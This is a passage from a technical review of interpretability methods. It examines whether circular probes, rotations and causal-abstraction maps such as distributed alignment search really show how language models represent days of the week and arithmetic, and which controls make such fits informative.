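With five components, a circular probe explains at least 50% of the variance for any order of the days. A score of 90% for weekdays is only a little better than nonsense labels would give, though the same score for 150 character counts would be overwhelming evidence. The five-component probe of Engels and colleagues is slightly less flexible, because it has no offset and they fitted it to 49 prompts. But prompts about the same day have similar activations, so the 49 prompts constrain the probe little more than seven points would.

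### A rotation for every order

In the full six dimensions, finding a matrix that carries each day to the next is no more demanding than finding a ring. Suppose we measure the seven centroids from their average and again put the days in alphabetical order. We can choose a matrix that sends Friday to Monday, Monday to Saturday, and so on for six of the days. The same matrix then automatically sends Wednesday back to Friday, because the seven centroids add up to zero.

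This matrix passes every test for a cyclic group. Applying it seven times returns each day to its start, and applying it three times moves each day forward three places in alphabetical order. In suitable coordinates, it rotates three planes by one, two and three sevenths of a turn, and the days form a regular heptagon in each plane. Such a matrix exists for all 360 orders, so we learn nothing about the network by finding one.

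The claim rules out more if the researcher chooses the plane without using the order of the days. Seven points in a plane have 12 independent coordinates once their average is set at the origin. If one matrix moves each day to the next, and the last back to the first, then the positions of the first two days determine all the others. Those two positions account for four coordinates, leaving eight that could have failed to fit.

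Requiring the matrix to preserve distances in the full space also helps. The 21 distances between pairs of days can then take only three values, for days that are one, two or three steps apart in the rotation. An alphabetical rotation would fail this test in a network that arranges the days in calendar order, because Friday would have to be as far from Monday as Saturday is from Sunday, although the first pair is three days apart and the second only one. But if a network stored the days as seven vectors that were all the same distance apart, every order would pass.

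The share of variance in the plane helps to detect that case. If the days' codes all differ equally from one another, any plane in which the days form a regular heptagon holds exactly a third of the variance. In the example where similarity halves with each step, the calendar plane holds 61%. The first two of six principal components always hold at least a third, so the baseline for a plot of the days is a third, not zero.

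### Controls that make a fit informative

The most direct control is to repeat the whole procedure with the days in the wrong order. There are only 360 possible orders, so the researcher can try them all. If the probe uses six components, every order will fit perfectly and the problem will be obvious. If it uses five, the researcher can check whether the calendar order fits clearly better than the average of 83%. Even if the calendar order fits best, it had a 1 in 360 chance of doing so by luck, and this test can't give stronger evidence with only seven values.

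The shuffling must give all prompts about the same day, such as Monday, the same wrong position. If the researcher shuffles the labels prompt by prompt, the probe has to map nearly identical activations to different positions and will fit badly. The true calendar order will then look impressive by comparison, although the probe may only have learned to tell seven names apart.

For the same reason, testing a probe on new sentences is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe fitted to one set of sentences may work perfectly on another because "Monday" has much the same activation in both. Success on the new sentences rules out noise in the averages as the source of the ring, but a probe fitted to a ring with the days in alphabetical order would succeed just as well.

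A probe for the days of the week can't be tested on new days, but a researcher can leave one day out, fit the probe to the other six and see where it places the seventh. Many probes fit six days perfectly, so we take the one with the smallest weights. If the seven codes are equally different, this probe places the missing day on the wrong side of the circle, a sixth of the radius from the centre. In the example with halving similarities, it places the day in exactly the right direction, about half the radius from the centre. The test can therefore distinguish a network with a calendar order from one without, even though a probe fitted to all seven days fits perfectly in both.

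Testing on combinations absent from the model's training is better still, when the task allows it, as in the modular addition that Nanda and colleagues studied. But a language model's training text probably included all 49 weekday sums, so researchers can only hold some of them out when fitting the circle or rotation.

### What a successful swap proves

Interventions may not avoid these difficulties, because moving an activation along an arbitrary ring could sometimes change the output as the ring predicts. Suppose a network stores the seven days as equally different codes, and a researcher fits a ring to them in alphabetical order. Moving an activation from Monday's place on this ring to Friday's also brings it nearer to Friday's code than to any other day's. (No study reports this calculation either.) The later layers may then respond as if the question had named Friday, which would seem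 to confirm the alphabetical ring.

Swapping one day for another therefore tests whether the plane distinguishes the days. To find out whether their order matters, the researcher has to repeat the swap with rings fitted to shuffled days, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with shuffled numbers.

The risk grows when a researcher searches for whatever part of an activation produces the predicted output, as Feucht and colleagues did for calendar sums with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS belongs to an approach called causal abstraction, in which a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. To find that part, the researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, and then swaps the numbers that stand for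 the variable between inputs.

DAS allows only rotations of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The most important conditions of the proof, which they consider mild, are that the activations at each layer still distinguish all the inputs and that at each layer some activation leads to each possible answer. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to that answer. A network that had memorised 49 weekday sums would match both an algorithm that adds angles and one that adds numbers and subtracts 7.

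Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real networks. In one task, a sentence names two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Flexible maps matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. Since these models had learned nothing, the map had evidently supplied the algorithm. On a task with yes-or-no answers, the best maps reached over 80% with small random networks, compared with about 50% for guessing.

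### Limiting the map, or testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised the underlying problem in philosophy, arguing that naive accounts of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps between the two. If every map is permitted, the claim that a system implements an algorithm is empty, but a rotation is a modest map. The paper describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers could not match sets of its neurons to the steps of the expected algorithm, but rotating the layer was enough to reveal those steps.

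An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply, because they knew the right answer in advance. The expressions "(*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*)" and "*B* and (*A* or *C*)" always have the same value, but calculating them takes different intermediate steps. They trained one network to use the steps of the first expression and another to use those of the second. Linear maps matched each network perfectly to its own algorithm but scored only about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. Flexible maps scored almost the same for both algorithms.

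Simple maps find only what a network stores in a simple way. Some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, and a linear search would miss this. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

The other reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, even their flexible maps failed on the random language model. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked reasonably well. The random model's earlier score of 100% apparently depended on the same names appearing in both training and testing.

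This control is hard to apply to the calendar because there is no second set of weekdays. A researcher could train the map on questions about five of the days and test it on the other two, but testing it on new pairs of the same seven names would repeat the mistake. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between calendar questions and plain addition come closer to this control, because they trained the map within each task and then used it across tasks.

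### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

A linear map that works on new inputs can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a network has one direction that separates two kinds of input and another, unrelated direction that changes the output. Suppose an extra neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but affects nothing. A different direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a researcher copies values along a direction halfway between these two, the difference in gender also shifts the activation along the verb direction. The network then appears to choose the verb's form based on the subject's gender.

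Researchers found a realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. To add 27 and 64, a person would carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does the same, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into this sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find such a variable with rotations, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear map, which worked on sums kept out of its training.

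Two further tests suggest that the model does not use this variable. Deleting the plane the map found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes gave about the same accuracy. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. The researchers also moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart, but both groups were in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by ten only along the perpendicular direction. By contrast, the model probably does use the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb.

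The calendar results meet these standards fairly well. Deleting the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found did serious damage, unlike deleting the plane for the carry. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues is also less prone to this problem. They fitted it to the positions of the days rather than to the model's answers, so the fitting would not favour a direction just because it changes the output.

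Tighter limits on the map might exclude some of the false features. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, whereas the general proof in *Parasite Features* relies on magnifying a small difference until it changes the output. But Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for rotations, which preserve length, so a limit on length can't remove the problem entirely.

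### Many explanations for one small network

Competing explanations can fit the same network even without a trained map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and calculates XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and combine the results.

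The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. Across many networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match, and larger networks had more matches.

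*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. In the XOR network, neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The problem is probably less severe for larger tasks than these numbers suggest. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation can be tested on very few distinct cases, as can a probe for the seven days of the week. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to calculate several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that task also has only two answers.

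Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe the same motion differently but make the same predictions. Several explanations of a network may be equally acceptable if the aim is to predict or control it. Some rival accounts are also partly compatible, such as the matrix-based and coset-based accounts for permutations. If researchers want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest will be enough. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover every part of the network, or to give a causal reason for leaving a part out.

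Testing a wider range of calendar sums would be a practical way to rule out some candidate explanations. An explanation fitted to "six months after August" also has to predict what the same neurons do when a question counts backwards or asks for the distance between two dates. Feucht and colleagues did not test either kind of question.
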